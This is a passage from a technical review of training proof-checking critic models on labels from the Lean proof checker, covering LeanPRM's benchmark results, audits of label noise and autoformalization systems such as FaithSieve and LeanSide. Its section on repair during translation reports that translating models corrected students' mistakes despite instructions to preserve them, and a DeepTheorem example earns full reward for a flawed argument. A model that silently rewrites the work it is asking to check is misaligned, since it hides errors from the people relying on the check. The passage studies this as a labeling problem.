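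The copy trained to solve problems improved from 30.0% to 47.5% accuracy on its own validation problems, but as a critic it beat the untrained model only on LeanPRM-Bench, by a tenth of a point. General practice in mathematics therefore doesn't explain LeanPRM's gains.

Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench provide the best evidence, because people labeled their proofs, which came from other pipelines. But the improvement over the untrained model on Hard2Verify is misleading, because training on LeanPRM teaches the answer format as well as the mathematics. The untrained model scored 37.1, well below guessing, because the scoring program counts answers it can't read as wrong.

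Results for a larger model, Qwen3-8B, show how much this matters. In the LeanPRM team's tests, training on LeanPRM raised its score from 52.4 to 66.7. But Pandit and colleagues got 77.6 from the untrained model with their own prompt and a limit of 32,000 tokens. The LeanPRM critic's 9.7-point lead over the PRM800K critic is more convincing, since both were trained on the same format.

The team repeated each test three times, and the trained critics' scores varied little. But the repeats used the same trained models, so they don't show how much the results would change between training runs.

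### The loss on ProcessBench

The PRM800K critic scored highest on ProcessBench, by 8.1 points. Training on LeanPRM raised the score there only from 74.3 to 74.9. One likely reason is that ProcessBench, like PRM800K, consists mostly of short solutions to problems with a final answer, whereas LeanPRM consists of proofs.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think most of the gap comes from a difference in labeling. LeanPRM counts a step as wrong if it lacks justification, whereas the ProcessBench annotators counted a missing justification as an error only if it affected the validity of the solution. A critic trained on LeanPRM should therefore flag an error too early when a step is true but poorly justified.

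In a separate, longer run, the number of flags placed before the true first error rose from 158 to 236 and then to 379 as training went on, out of 2,221 flawed solutions. However, the training data changed during that run, so the increase could have another cause. Experts could determine how many of these early flags point to a real gap in the argument by reading them.

### Choosing one proof out of sixteen

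The team also ran a best-of-16 test on IMO-GradingBench. The critic reads 16 solutions to a problem, and the procedure picks one at random from those the critic accepts. If the critic accepts none, the procedure picks from all 16.

With the LeanPRM critic, 35.9% of the chosen solutions were correct, compared with 32.4% for random selection and 33.2% for the PRM800K critic. The PRM800K critic did little better than chance because it accepted about 79% of solutions, although only 30% were fully correct. The LeanPRM critic's advantage stopped growing once there were eight solutions to choose from.

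A gain of 3.5 points is small for a critic with a balanced accuracy of 66.4. At that accuracy, at least 39% of all the solutions it accepts are correct, nine points above the 30% in the whole set. The gain may be smaller than nine points because the accuracy figure pools all 30 problems. A critic can raise that figure by accepting more solutions to easy problems, where more of them are correct, but this does not help it choose between two solutions to the same problem. The test also counts every problem equally, including any with no correct solution, where no critic can improve the result.

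### Larger and smaller critics

The team also trained critics with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters. Each cell gives the score before and after 500 updates on LeanPRM.

| Benchmark | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 22.7 → 54.0 | 48.2 → 74.7 | 45.7 → 75.0 |
| Hard2Verify | 3.6 → 61.8 | 37.1 → 72.8 | 52.4 → 66.7 |
| ProcessBench | 3.2 → 34.9 | 74.3 → 74.9 | 79.5 → 79.3 |
| PRMBench | 3.5 → 27.7 | 42.5 → 47.4 | 47.6 → 48.0 |
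| IMO-GradingBench | 48.4 → 58.4 | 53.8 → 66.4 | 58.4 → 67.2 |

The smallest model made the largest gains, but many of them came from learning to format its answers. Before training, it gave a readable answer for fewer than one proof in five on three of the benchmarks. After training, it scored 54.0 on LeanPRM-Bench, only slightly more than a critic that accepts everything.

Doubling the size from 4B to 8B made little difference after training. The larger critic did worse on Hard2Verify, partly because 9% of its answers were unreadable, compared with 2% for the 4B critic. On readable answers, the two scored 74.7 and 75.1. Scores on ProcessBench and PRMBench hardly changed. With only three sizes and one training run at each, these results don't show that LeanPRM would improve a much larger critic.

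### How the small critic compares with commercial models

On LeanPRM-Bench, the trained 4B critic scored higher than Claude Sonnet 5 and almost as high as GPT-5.6 Sol. All four commercial models scored well above it on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench, by at least 14 points on the latter.

The close result on LeanPRM-Bench partly reflects how LeanPRM labels its proofs. One flawed 19-step proof is supposed to find two numbers at which a sum of functions equals zero. It establishes an inequality, introduces a symbol for a sum, and stops without finding either number. LeanPRM labels the last step of an unfinished proof incorrect, but all four commercial models labeled all 19 steps correct. The prompt does not mention this rule, so the commercial models had no access to it, whereas a critic trained on LeanPRM can learn it from the labels.

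All four commercial models mislabeled this proof and 25 others. The critic from the longer training run, which had 1,582 updates on three versions of the data, labeled 8 of the 26 exactly as LeanPRM did. The same critic mislabeled 12 of the 128 proofs that all four commercial models labeled correctly. In one of those 12, a step states an algebraic identity with the wrong coefficient on one term. All four commercial models and the PRM800K critic flagged the step, but the LeanPRM critic accepted the whole proof. This was an ordinary algebra mistake, not a dispute about how much justification a step needs.

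Larger models can also do well on Hard2Verify without Lean. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) have a model search each part of a proof for possible errors, then check each suspected error separately. With the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and a limit of 5% on the share of sound proofs rejected, this method rejected 84.7% of the flawed proofs, compared with 69.2% when the same model voted repeatedly on whole proofs. These figures are not balanced accuracies, so they can't be compared directly with the scores in the table.

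### Are Lean's labels the reason for the gains?

The two datasets in the main comparison differ in more than the source of their labels. LeanPRM contains theorems with proofs by recent Claude models, while PRM800K contains GPT-4's solutions to problems with a final answer. A critic trained on LeanPRM might do better on proofs simply because it trained on proofs.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how much of LeanPRM's gain comes from Lean's labels. Training another critic on the same proofs, with the steps labeled by a strong model instead, would settle this, but they didn't run that experiment. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar comparison when they labeled the same 860,000 solutions in two ways.

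Labels from models can train a useful critic of proofs. For *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected five judgments of each proof from three models and kept the proof only if all five agreed. People then checked samples from each batch and agreed with 94.3% of the labels in the batches that passed. The resulting 20,904 examples each have one label for the whole proof and none for its steps. Training on them raised an 8B model's accuracy on the team's own test from 71.6% to 76.8%, and a 32B model's from 72.5% to 82.4%. The proofs, base models and tests all differ from LeanPRM's, so these gains do not show which kind of label is better.

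Requiring the judges to agree discards every proof on which they differ, and those are likely to be the hardest to assess. If all the judges make the same mistake, their unanimous label will be wrong. Lean can label a proof even when the models disagree, so its labels could give a critic information that current models lack. The experiment with two sets of labels on the same proofs would test this, especially on the proofs where Lean and the model judge disagree.

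LeanPRM-Bench can't show whether the Lean-trained critic works on proofs by models other than Claude, because the benchmark's proofs and labels come from the same pipeline as the training data. Claude models wrote the proofs in both, so a critic could raise its score by learning Claude's style and typical mistakes. It might then miss errors that Claude rarely makes. The Lean-trained critic's lead over the PRM800K critic on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench shows that at least some of what it learned applies to proofs by other models.

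## How accurate are labels taken from a proof checker?

If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement is a theorem, unless the proof contains placeholders or the kernel has a fault. But a claim may still be true even if Lean rejects a proof of it. LeanPRM uses both outcomes as labels, so its "correct" labels are more reliable than its "incorrect" ones.

### Why a formal step fails

Sometimes a claim in a proof is false. For example, one proof in LeanPRM-Bench states that two algebraic expressions are equal for all positive numbers a, b and c, but at a = 1, b = 2 and c = 1, the first is 44 and the second is 74.

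Sometimes the claim is true but the proof doesn't justify it. Another LeanPRM-Bench theorem concerns 1985 distinct whole numbers with no prime factor above 23. Step 5 of the proof claims that any n such numbers contain at least (n − 512)/2 separate pairs whose products are perfect squares. This is true, but Lean rejected the proof's induction, and LeanPRM records an unjustified assumption.

Sometimes the mathematics is sound and only its encoding fails, as in the proof that 2^d − 1 divides 2^n − 1, which names a library theorem in a form that Lean does not accept. Lean gives an error for this step as it does for false and unjustified ones, but a good critic should accept this step and object to the others.

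Even a careful reader can struggle to tell these apart. The induction in the 1985 problem is standard. Among more than 512 such numbers, two must agree on which primes divide them an odd number of times, so their product is a square. Removing that pair and repeating the argument gives enough pairs. The Lean version appears to count the square roots of the products instead of the pairs, and two pairs can share a root, as 1 × 36 and 4 × 9 do. The fault may therefore lie in the encoding of step 5. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both accepted that step and first objected to step 6, where the English proof also switches to counting roots.

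*Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that translates Euclid's proofs into Lean sentence by sentence. The paper lists five reasons why the system may fail to prove a step. Only two are faults in the text: a mistake by Euclid or an error in the English edition. The others are that the model is not capable enough, a reviewer approved a bad translation, or the formal system has limits.

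### The chance that a failed check means a real error

Let E mean that a proof contains a mathematical error and F mean that its check fails. Bayes' rule gives the chance of an error after a failure:

$$P(E \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid E)\,P(E)}{P(F \mid E)\,P(E) + P(F \mid \text{not } E)\,P(\text{not } E)}$$

Suppose 30 of 100 proofs contain an error, and Lean rejects all 30 along with 21 (30%) of the 70 sound proofs. Then 30 of the 51 rejected proofs, or about 59%, contain an error, while all 49 accepted proofs are sound.

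The chance that a rejected proof contains a real error depends heavily on how often the prover makes mistakes. If only 5 of the 100 proofs contained an error and Lean still rejected 30% of the sound ones, that chance would fall to about 15%. Choosing difficult theorems, as LeanPRM does, raises the share of real errors, but it may also produce more encoding failures, since harder arguments tend to be harder to write in Lean.

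### What LeanPRM's audits found

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 judge samples of their data without seeing the labels. The first audit covered 100 proofs from the pool before the team removed any error classes, and Opus 5 gave a usable answer for 99. It disputed the label on 1 of the 52 proofs labeled correct. Of the 47 labeled incorrect, it found an error in 27 and none in 20.

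By this measure, an "incorrect" label on a proof was right about 57% of the time. The team does not report how often the judge and LeanPRM placed the error at the same step, so the step labels may be less accurate.

In the second audit, Opus 5 judged 30 flagged steps from each of six error classes. A step counted as sound if its claim was true and the earlier steps justified it adequately.

| Class of first error | Kept in the corpus? | Steps judged sound | Share of flawed proofs before filtering |
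|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong rewrite direction | No | 28 of 30 | 2.7% |
| Theorem misapplication | No | 26 of 30 | 9.2% |
| Other formalization failure | No | 26 of 30 | 9.5% |
| Misuse of automation | No | 23 of 30 | 13.4% |
| Unjustified assumption | Yes | 13 of 30 | 21.3% |
| Invalid inequality bound | Yes | 13 of 30 | 11.3% |

If these rates hold for the whole pool, about five in six of the proofs the team removed had been flagged at a sound step, and the filter discarded roughly 400 real errors.

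The two mathematical classes in the table are the largest that the team kept, and they supply about half of the flawed proofs in the final corpus. If 13 in 30 of their flagged steps are sound, then at least a fifth of all the flawed proofs have their first "incorrect" label on a sound step. The total could be higher, because the team did not audit the other four mathematical classes. The samples are also small, so the true rate in a class where 13 out of 30 flagged steps were sound could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 61%.

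Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute most of these cases to encoding failures that the reviewing model mistook for mathematical errors. But the judge, Opus 5, was also a model, and no person checked its answers. It may have missed real errors, especially since other Claude models wrote the proofs and may share its blind spots. That would make the labels look less accurate than they are.

The prompt for the second audit may have had the opposite effect, encouraging Opus 5 to find fault, because it told the model that a proof checker had flagged the step as the first incorrect one. A sample graded by mathematicians would help settle how accurate the labels are.

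### How can training work with so many wrong labels?

Despite this noise, the LeanPRM critic beat the PRM800K critic on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench, where experts supplied the labels.

One likely reason is that the "correct" labels are much cleaner. Another is that random noise does not reverse the signal. Suppose the pipeline wrongly flags 20% of sound steps at random. A step with probability $p$ of being wrong then gets an "incorrect" label with probability

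$$p + 0.2\,(1 - p)$$

The probability of an "incorrect" label rises with $p$, the probability that the step is wrong, so a critic that learns to predict the labels will still rank steps correctly by how likely they are to be wrong. But it will be too strict, because an "incorrect" label becomes more likely than not once $p$ exceeds 0.375. The critic will therefore flag steps with $p$ between 0.375 and 0.5, which are more likely right than wrong.

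The training method may also limit the harm from wrong labels, because it reinforces only responses with above-average rewards. If a sound proof is labeled "incorrect" and all eight responses accept the proof, they all earn 0, so the rewards don't favor any response. The wrong label does harm mainly when the critic is unsure about the proof.

The team's longer run is consistent with some tolerance for label noise. It spent 750 of its 1,582 updates on the unfiltered pool, yet the resulting critic scored 79.0 on Hard2Verify and 71.8 on IMO-GradingBench, compared with 72.8 and 66.4 for the main critic. It also trained for three times as long, which may explain the difference. Training one critic on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, for the same number of updates, would show how much the filter matters.

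Label errors are more harmful when they follow a pattern. Encoding failures probably cluster in arguments that are awkward to write in Lean, such as the counting argument in the 1985 problem. A critic could learn to mark such arguments as wrong even when they are sound. Researchers could test for this by comparing the critic's false alarm rates across topics on proofs that experts had graded as correct.

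### When is a missing justification an error?

Some disagreements over labels come from different standards rather than mistakes. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity, but LeanPRM does not require this. Suppose a solution states a true bound without proof in step 3 and makes an arithmetic mistake in step 6. A critic trained on LeanPRM should flag step 3, but the ProcessBench label may be step 6, in which case the critic gets no credit for that solution.

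Experts also disagree about where a solution first goes wrong. ProcessBench began with three annotators per solution and added up to two more until three agreed. Among the Omni-MATH solutions labeled as flawed, the first three annotators all agreed on only 47.8%, compared with 80.1% of those labeled correct. ProcessBench discarded about 30% of all solutions, mostly because no three of the five annotators agreed, so it leaves out many of the most debatable cases.

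Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute most of their critic's deficit on ProcessBench to this difference in standards, citing the rise in early flags during the longer run. They call the explanation untested because only the last two of their three checkpoints share training data and nobody has checked whether the early flags mark real gaps.

The count also rose unevenly, from 158 to 236 over 750 updates and then to 379 over the next 50, so it may vary a lot from one checkpoint to the next. Another possible explanation for the increase is that wrong labels taught the critic to flag sound steps. By update 1,282 it had trained extensively on the unfiltered pool, where many sound steps were labeled "incorrect". The critic is applying a stricter standard than the benchmark if its early flags mark real gaps, but it is making mistakes and needs better labels if they mark sound steps.

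### Certified refutations

An "incorrect" label does not have to come from a failed proof. Lean can also check a refutation, and an accepted refutation is as reliable as an accepted proof. Mao and colleagues use two kinds. Write $\alpha$ for the theorem's hypotheses, $\varphi$ for the claim in the step and $v$ for the objects involved:

$$\alpha \vdash \neg \varphi \qquad\qquad \vdash \exists v\; \neg(\alpha \rightarrow \varphi)$$

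The formula on the left means that the hypotheses prove the claim false. Mao and colleagues refuted an AI-written proof about isosceles triangles this way. The proof claimed that an angle below the base was a right angle, but the angle is always larger than that. The formula on the right means that some objects satisfy the hypotheses but violate the claim. The values a = 1, b = 2 and c = 1 are such a counterexample to the false identity in LeanPRM-Bench.

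Researchers apply the same idea to whole theorems. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) describes trying to prove the negation of statements that its prover could not solve. The negation must cover the whole theorem, including its variables and assumptions. For example, the negation of "every n is even" is "some n is odd", not "every n is odd". *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) includes a prompt that recommends writing the disproof as the literal negation of the whole theorem. The prompt also forbids an AI prover from attempting a disproof merely because the proof seems hard, and calls "I cannot prove it, so it must be false" a fallacy.

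A failed attempt to refute a statement is also inconclusive. In the project behind *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026), one role is to attack proposed statements, if possible with counterexamples that run in Lean. The paper warns that failing to find a counterexample is not evidence that a statement is true.

A labeling system therefore needs a third outcome. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classifies each checked claim as passed, refuted or inconclusive, and counts a search that reaches its ten-minute limit as inconclusive. Using GPT-5.4, the system wrongly rejected 14 of 153 correct olympiad proofs, compared with 33 for GPT-5.4 alone. Each missed 8 of the 197 flawed proofs. Other parts of the system, including its division of proofs into smaller steps, also contributed to this result.

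LeanPRM could follow a similar rule by trying to refute the step after each failure and discarding the proof if the refutation fails. The remaining error labels would be certain, at least for the formal text, but they would mark only false claims. A true claim cannot be refuted, so this method can never confirm that a step is true but unjustified.

Mao and colleagues use "gap" to mean a missing step that creates no contradiction. They marked 52 gaps in the first three books of Euclid's *Elements*, including two wrong citations in the English edition. One theorem concerns two lines that cross inside a circle. Euclid proves it when both lines or neither pass through the center, but omits the case where only one does. The theorem is also true in that case, so the omission creates no contradiction.

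FoVer's logic problems avoid this difficulty because each step has to follow from the premises it lists. A step in an ordinary proof also relies on background knowledge that the author leaves unstated. Someone has to decide how much readers can fill in, and Mao and colleagues acknowledge that this decision is subjective. A critic trained only on certified refutations might never learn to object to gaps, so it could accept a "proof" that merely restates a true theorem.

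### Statements made false on purpose

Researchers can also create false statements by altering true ones. In *DeepTheorem*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) do this to train models that write proofs in English. They start with 121,000 theorems and have a model write variants that either follow from the original or contradict it. For example, if a theorem concludes that x > 1, then x > 0 is also true and x < 1 is false. This produces 242,000 statements to prove or disprove. The reward depends only on whether the final answer, "proved" or "disproved", is right.

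OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the proofs of the original theorems, and no proof checker is involved, so a label can be wrong because o3-mini made a mistake or because the rewriting changed the meaning. Lean could certify a label by checking a proof of the original theorem and a proof that the variant contradicts it. The label would still apply only to the statement, not to any step of an argument about it.

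A sample answer from *DeepTheorem* shows why that matters. The problem takes a polynomial P of degree n > 1 with integer coefficients and applies it k times to get Q. The model has to prove or disprove that Q has more than n integer fixed points, meaning integers x with Q(x) = x. It correctly answers "disproved". One example, P(x) = x² + 1, is enough to show this, because P(x) is always greater than x, so each application gives a larger number and Q has no fixed points.

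The model instead gives an argument that Q can never have more than n integer fixed points. The argument relies on an unproved claim that at most n integers are preperiodic, meaning that repeatedly applying P to them eventually produces a repeating pattern. The claim is false because x² − 2 has degree 2, but all five integers from −2 to 2 are preperiodic under it. The team nevertheless describes the answer as a clear and correct disproof, and it would receive the full reward under their training rule. If the reward had required a refutation that Lean could check, the example x² + 1 would have passed and this argument would have received no reward.

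## Can existing English proofs be translated and checked?

LeanPRM has one model write the English and the Lean together, so it can label only that model's proofs. A critic will mostly read proofs by students, mathematicians and other models, and these come without Lean. To label them, a pipeline first has to translate them into a formal language, a task called autoformalization.

Autoformalization was first used to produce formal data and proofs, rather than to check English ones. According to *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), Wu and colleagues used language models in 2022 to translate mathematical statements into formal ones because formal data was scarce. In *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, from the same year, a model drafted an informal proof in English and turned it into a formal outline, and automated provers filled in the rest. The goal was a formal proof of the theorem, so it did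 not matter if the provers fixed a mistake in the draft. When the goal is to check an existing English proof, the translation has to preserve any mistakes, or Lean cannot reject them.

### One step, from English to a result

FaithSieve, the system by Wang and colleagues that classifies claims as passed, refuted or inconclusive, takes a proof in numbered steps and looks for the first wrong one. One of its examples concerns a quadratic f(x) = ax² + bx + c with c/a = 8, f(−2) = 20 and f(1) = 14. A step in the proof concludes that a = 4/3. FaithSieve handles it in five stages:

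1. Split the proof. A model rewrites each numbered step as smaller steps with one inference each. Its instructions forbid it to correct anything. Here the small step is the claim that a = 4/3.
2. Make the context explicit. The model lists everything the proof has established so far, along with the current goal. Since c = 8a, the two values of f give 12a − 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14, so both equations go on the list.
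3. Translate. The model writes down what the step has to establish, which is that a = 4/3 follows from the list, and turns this into a Lean statement. A separate check compares the meaning of the two versions.
4. Try to prove it. FaithSieve tries to prove claims that look right and to refute claims that look wrong. In this case it attempts a refutation, and Lean accepts a proof that a is not 4/3.
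5. Map the result back. Each small step keeps a pointer to the numbered step it came from, so the refutation counts against that numbered step.

With most of the context left out, the theorem that Lean accepts is:

$$12a - 2b = 20,\quad 9a + b = 14 \;\;\vdash\;\; a \neq \tfrac{4}{3}$$

The second stage matters more than it may seem. If the list had contained only the equation 12a − 2b = 20, a = 4/3 and b = −2 would have satisfied it, and no refutation would have existed.

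Adding twice the second equation to the first gives 30a = 48, so a is 8/5. The explanation Wang and colleagues print with this example incorrectly gives 30a = 24 and a = 4/5. Lean had checked only that a is not 4/3, so it could not catch the error.

Proof attempts take a lot of compute, so FaithSieve first scans all the small steps and sends only the suspicious ones on for closer checks. On 350 olympiad-style proofs, it selected 1,720 of 5,458 steps. In a sample of 25 flawed proofs, the selected steps included the first error in 23.

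### What a failed check counts for

FaithSieve uses its results to judge proofs, but the same results could serve as step labels for training a critic. Proved and refuted claims are easy to label. Pipelines differ most in how they handle claims that Lean neither proves nor refutes.

Safe treats such a failure as weak evidence. It scores solutions to problems with a final answer so that the best of several can be chosen. GPT-4o turns each step into a Lean theorem that would support it, and a prover makes up to 16 attempts to prove the theorem. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the step is about remainders after division by 7, and the theorem states that if n leaves remainder 2, then (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) leaves the same remainder as 4 × 6 × 1.

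Every step ends in one of four states: no check needed, translation failed, proved, or not proved. A tiny neural network turns the sequence of states into a score without using the solution's text. Liu and colleagues trained it to predict whether a solution reaches the right answer. Safe then combines this score with one from an ordinary process reward model.

The team had good reason not to reject every unproved step. In one run, 30,809 of 43,652 steps became valid Lean statements, and the prover proved 25,017 of them. Solutions with correct final answers contained 56.7% of the proved steps and 40.4% of the unproved ones. Some proved steps should be expected in solutions with wrong answers, since a solution can contain many correct steps and still go wrong later.

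In a best-of-5 test with four models and three problem sets, Safe beat the Math-Shepherd reward model in all twelve comparisons, by 0.2 to 3.0 points. The score from the formal states alone did worse than Math-Shepherd in eleven of the twelve. Part of Safe's advantage may come from combining two scores of any kind. On MATH-500, a set of 500 high-school-level problems, the best pair of ordinary reward models scored 0.4 to 2.3 points below Safe.

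*HERMES* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives Lean to the model solving the problem. When the model makes an important claim, a prover tries to prove both the claim and its negation. The model can then build on a proved claim or revise a disproved one, but if both attempts fail, it has to check the claim itself. With this help, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 70% of the 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, up from 50% without it.

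HERMES also provides evidence that translation can limit accuracy more than proof does. On a set of harder problems, with one attempt at translating each claim, going from one proof attempt to 16 raised accuracy only from 15.6% to 16.6%. With four proof attempts, going from one translation attempt to four raised it from 16.6% to 30.3%. These gains may not carry over to a critic, because a critic has to judge the argument as written, while a model checking its own reasoning can rephrase a claim or try another approach.

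*LeanTutor* (Patel, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) gives failures much more weight. It translates students' proofs about the natural numbers one step at a time and, if Lean reports anything other than an unfinished goal, treats the step as the student's mistake. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the translation may be at fault instead. In their tests it would often have been, because GPT-4o-mini translated only 56.8% of steps correctly, even with a reference solution in its prompt.

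### Why correct and wrong steps need separate scores

*LeanSide*, a later system from the same group, provides the most useful measurements because experts judged both the students' steps and the translations. The group tested it in an advanced undergraduate course on linear algebra. One model breaks the student's proof into small claims and resolves vague references. Another writes each claim as a Lean statement with `sorry` in place of a proof. A prover then tries to fill in the proof. The student sees the result next to the Lean statement translated back into English.

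| | Correct steps | Wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,038 | 117 |
| Mistranslated | 18 | 22 |
| Translated faithfully, then accepted | 980 | 1 |
| Translated faithfully, then rejected | 40 | 94 |

When the translation was faithful, LeanSide gave the right result for 96% of correct steps and 99% of wrong ones. The one wrong step it accepted never reached Lean because the system had misclassified it as a restatement of a known fact. Counting mistranslations as failures lowers the figures to 94% and 80%. Overall accuracy across all 1,155 steps is then 93%, only three percentage points higher than accepting every step would score.

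LeanSide mistranslated 1.7% of the correct steps and 18.8% of the wrong ones, which are the steps a critic most needs to learn from.

Small error rates on steps also add up over a proof. LeanSide marked 15 of the 56 fully correct proofs as wrong or incomplete. Many of the rejected steps belonged to unusual solutions. For speed, LeanSide used a weaker prover with a small library of lemmas for the expected solutions, so it often failed on other solutions. Other steps failed because the student had not stated the dimensions of a matrix, which a human reader would have inferred.

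### Repair during translation

Twelve of LeanSide's mistranslations began with a small mistake by the student, such as leaving out a transpose so that two matrices could no longer be multiplied. Lean rejects a statement containing such a product before anyone tries to prove it. The translating model kept revising the statement until Lean accepted it, and so corrected the student's mistake despite instructions in its prompt to preserve the student's meaning.

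This is repair during translation, where a flawed English step becomes a sound formal one. A pipeline that copies Lean's result to the English will label the flawed step "correct". *LeanSide* does not report how many of the 22 mistranslated wrong steps passed. If all of them did, 23 of the 117 wrong steps would have received a "correct" label.

The prover can cause the same problem even if the translator doesn't change the theorem. For example, the flawed proof that k + k is at most 14 claims along the way that 2k is at most 2 × 5. A pipeline that translates only the theorem can prove it with a single call to `omega`. Lean accepts this new proof, which doesn't contain the false step.

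Checking each step separately prevents this, but the prover may still justify a true step in a way the author never intended. In one LeanSide session, the prover used the theorem's conclusion to prove a step leading up to it. In another, a student found that a step had passed only because both sides of an equation reduced to zero.

Giving the translator Lean's error messages makes it more likely to repair a solution's mistakes while translating. Leang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Theorem Prover as a Judge for Synthetic Data Generation*, translate whole solutions and return Lean's errors to the translator for up to five rounds, which raised the share of translations that Lean could run from 60% to 87%. They use the results to choose training data for problem-solving models. Two models answer each question. If Lean verifies both answers, both become examples to imitate, and if it verifies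 only one, the pair is used to train the model to prefer that one. A solution that passes because the translator repaired it enters the training data with its mistake intact.

A manual check of 54 solutions to grade-school-style problems suggests that the Lean-based judge rejects most wrong solutions. It accepted 3 of 17 wrong solutions and rejected 5 of 37 correct ones. OpenAI's o1-mini, judging without Lean, accepted 7 wrong solutions and rejected 12 correct ones. These counts assume that the row and column labels in the paper's table are swapped, because the printed table gives two different totals for the correct solutions in the same sample.

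### Which designs reduce repair?

LeanPRM limits repair by giving its writer only one attempt and no feedback, but this causes more failures unrelated to the mathematics. Pipelines that start from existing prose can limit repair in other ways.

One option is to fix the formal statement before the prover starts, as Safe, LeanSide and FaithSieve do, so that the prover can't change the claim to make it easier. The prover can still fill a gap in the English proof, and this is more likely when the steps are large. Smaller steps reduce this risk but require more translations.

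LeanTutor's results fit this account. With a reference solution available, step-by-step translation succeeded on 30.1% of incorrect proofs, compared with 21.9% for translating the whole proof at once. On correct proofs, whole-proof translation did better, succeeding on 26.7% compared with 18.0%. Seeing the whole argument may make it easier for a model to produce working Lean, but also to fill in a missing step. The differences are modest for samples of about 150 proofs, and the incorrect proofs were artificial, made by deleting a step from a correct one.

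Another option is to compare the formal statement with the English before trusting any proof of it. FaithSieve has a model rate the match on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$S = \sqrt{S_{\text{prem}} \times S_{\text{conc}}} \times S_{\text{hol}}$$

$S_{\text{prem}}$ and $S_{\text{conc}}$ measure how well the Lean statement preserves the premises and the conclusion, respectively. $S_{\text{hol}}$ is an overall rating that falls if, for example, the translation reverses an implication. Dropping one of four premises from an otherwise perfect translation gives a combined score of √0.75, or about 0.87. Replacing the conclusion with an unrelated one gives a combined score of 0, however good the rest is. If the combined score is too low, the model revises the statement, and if the revisions fail, the result is inconclusive.

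Wang and colleagues tested both safeguards by removing them. The table shows how often each version gave the right answer on the 350 olympiad-style proofs. A right answer meant labeling a sound proof "correct" or identifying the first wrong step in a flawed one.

| Version | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads the proof once, no Lean | 72.3% | 53.7% |
| Small steps, reviewed in English only | 73.4% | 71.1% |
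| Lean, but without small steps | 60.9% | 62.3% |
| Lean, but with a loosened or disabled meaning check | 70.9% | 70.9% |
| Full FaithSieve | 81.4% | 74.0% |

With GPT-5.4, removing either safeguard made the system worse than the same model reading the proof once. Evidence from Lean hurt performance when it concerned too large a step or the wrong claim. With both safeguards, formal and arithmetic checks added 8 points for GPT-5.4 but only about 3 for the smaller Qwen model, which gained far more from splitting the proof.

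Neither safeguard is fully reliable. In an audit of 50 proofs, splitting failed to preserve the first error in 7, despite the instruction to correct nothing. The meaning check relies on a model, and in another audit it accepted 13 of 20 statements that human experts judged unfaithful.

LeanSide instead has the author check the translation. Students who compared the English rendering with their own step agreed with the experts on 83% of the unfaithful translations. Most of the ones they missed had a green mark beside them, which drew the students' attention elsewhere. A pipeline that labels thousands of proofs usually can't consult their authors.

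LeanSide also measures how much the prover had to add. Its library marks certain lemmas as steps that the course expects students to write out. If the prover needs more than one of these to justify a single step, the student gets a warning about a large jump. If it needs more than two to finish the proof, the system treats the proof as incomplete. Counting these lemmas makes it less vague how much a proof may leave to the reader, but people had to decide which lemmas to mark for each of the course's 14 problems.

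### What the extra checking costs

In a test on 50 problems, FaithSieve with GPT-5.4 used about 125,000 tokens per problem, 137 times as many as one direct reading. At that rate, labeling a corpus the size of LeanPRM's would take about 1.3 billion tokens.

Extra tokens alone don't explain FaithSieve's gain on 200 reasoning problems about arithmetic, shuffled objects and brackets. In Wang and colleagues' test with the Qwen model, FaithSieve scored 61.0%. A vote among 241 direct readings used about the same number of tokens and scored 51.0%. An English-only procedure with several rounds of challenge and defense used 83% as many tokens and scored 55.5%. However, none of these problems requires a proof of the kind in the main test.

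On 200 university-level proofs, FaithSieve with GPT-5.4 gave exactly the right answer for 84.5%, compared with 75.0% for a direct reading. Most of the improvement came from wrongly rejecting fewer sound proofs, 9 of 130 compared with 22. However, it accepted 6 of the 70 flawed proofs, compared with 4 for the direct reading. A critic trained on such labels might raise fewer false alarms without getting better at noticing flawed proofs.

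### How far had automatic formalization come by late 2026?

Most of the translators and provers in these experiments are well behind the best available in late 2026. The length of a formal proof is now less of an obstacle than it used to be. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines of Lean, as the security firm Trail of Bits notes in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*.

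But formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem was easier in one respect than checking a student's proof. Mathematicians already knew the theorem was true, and any valid proof would do, so the AI could fill gaps in the published arguments or take another route. A checker that did this to a student's proof would hide the errors it was meant to find. The Fermat proof therefore shows that AI can write formal mathematics on an enormous scale, but not that it can translate a flawed proof into Lean with the mistakes intact.

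*LeanSide* predicts that stronger provers will cause fewer label errors by rejecting sound steps, but will only slightly reduce those caused by mistranslation. A stronger prover can also fill larger gaps, so repair could become more common unless the pipeline limits what the prover may add.

Proofs in subjects that Lean's library covers thinly also still take a lot of work to check. Ospanov and colleagues looked at 100 steps that their prover had proved and 100 for which it found neither a proof nor a disproof. Geometry accounted for 7 of the proved steps and 30 of the unresolved ones. They count more than 56,000 algebra entries in the library and about 5,800 geometry entries. A dataset of labels from translated proofs would therefore contain a lot of algebra and little geometry, unless someone first extended the library or labeled the geometry by hand.

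## How often does the formal version say something else?

Lean can't check faithfulness, which is whether a formal statement means the same as its English version. A statement compiles if its syntax and types are valid, even if its meaning differs from the English, so a label taken from a translated proof is only as reliable as the translation.

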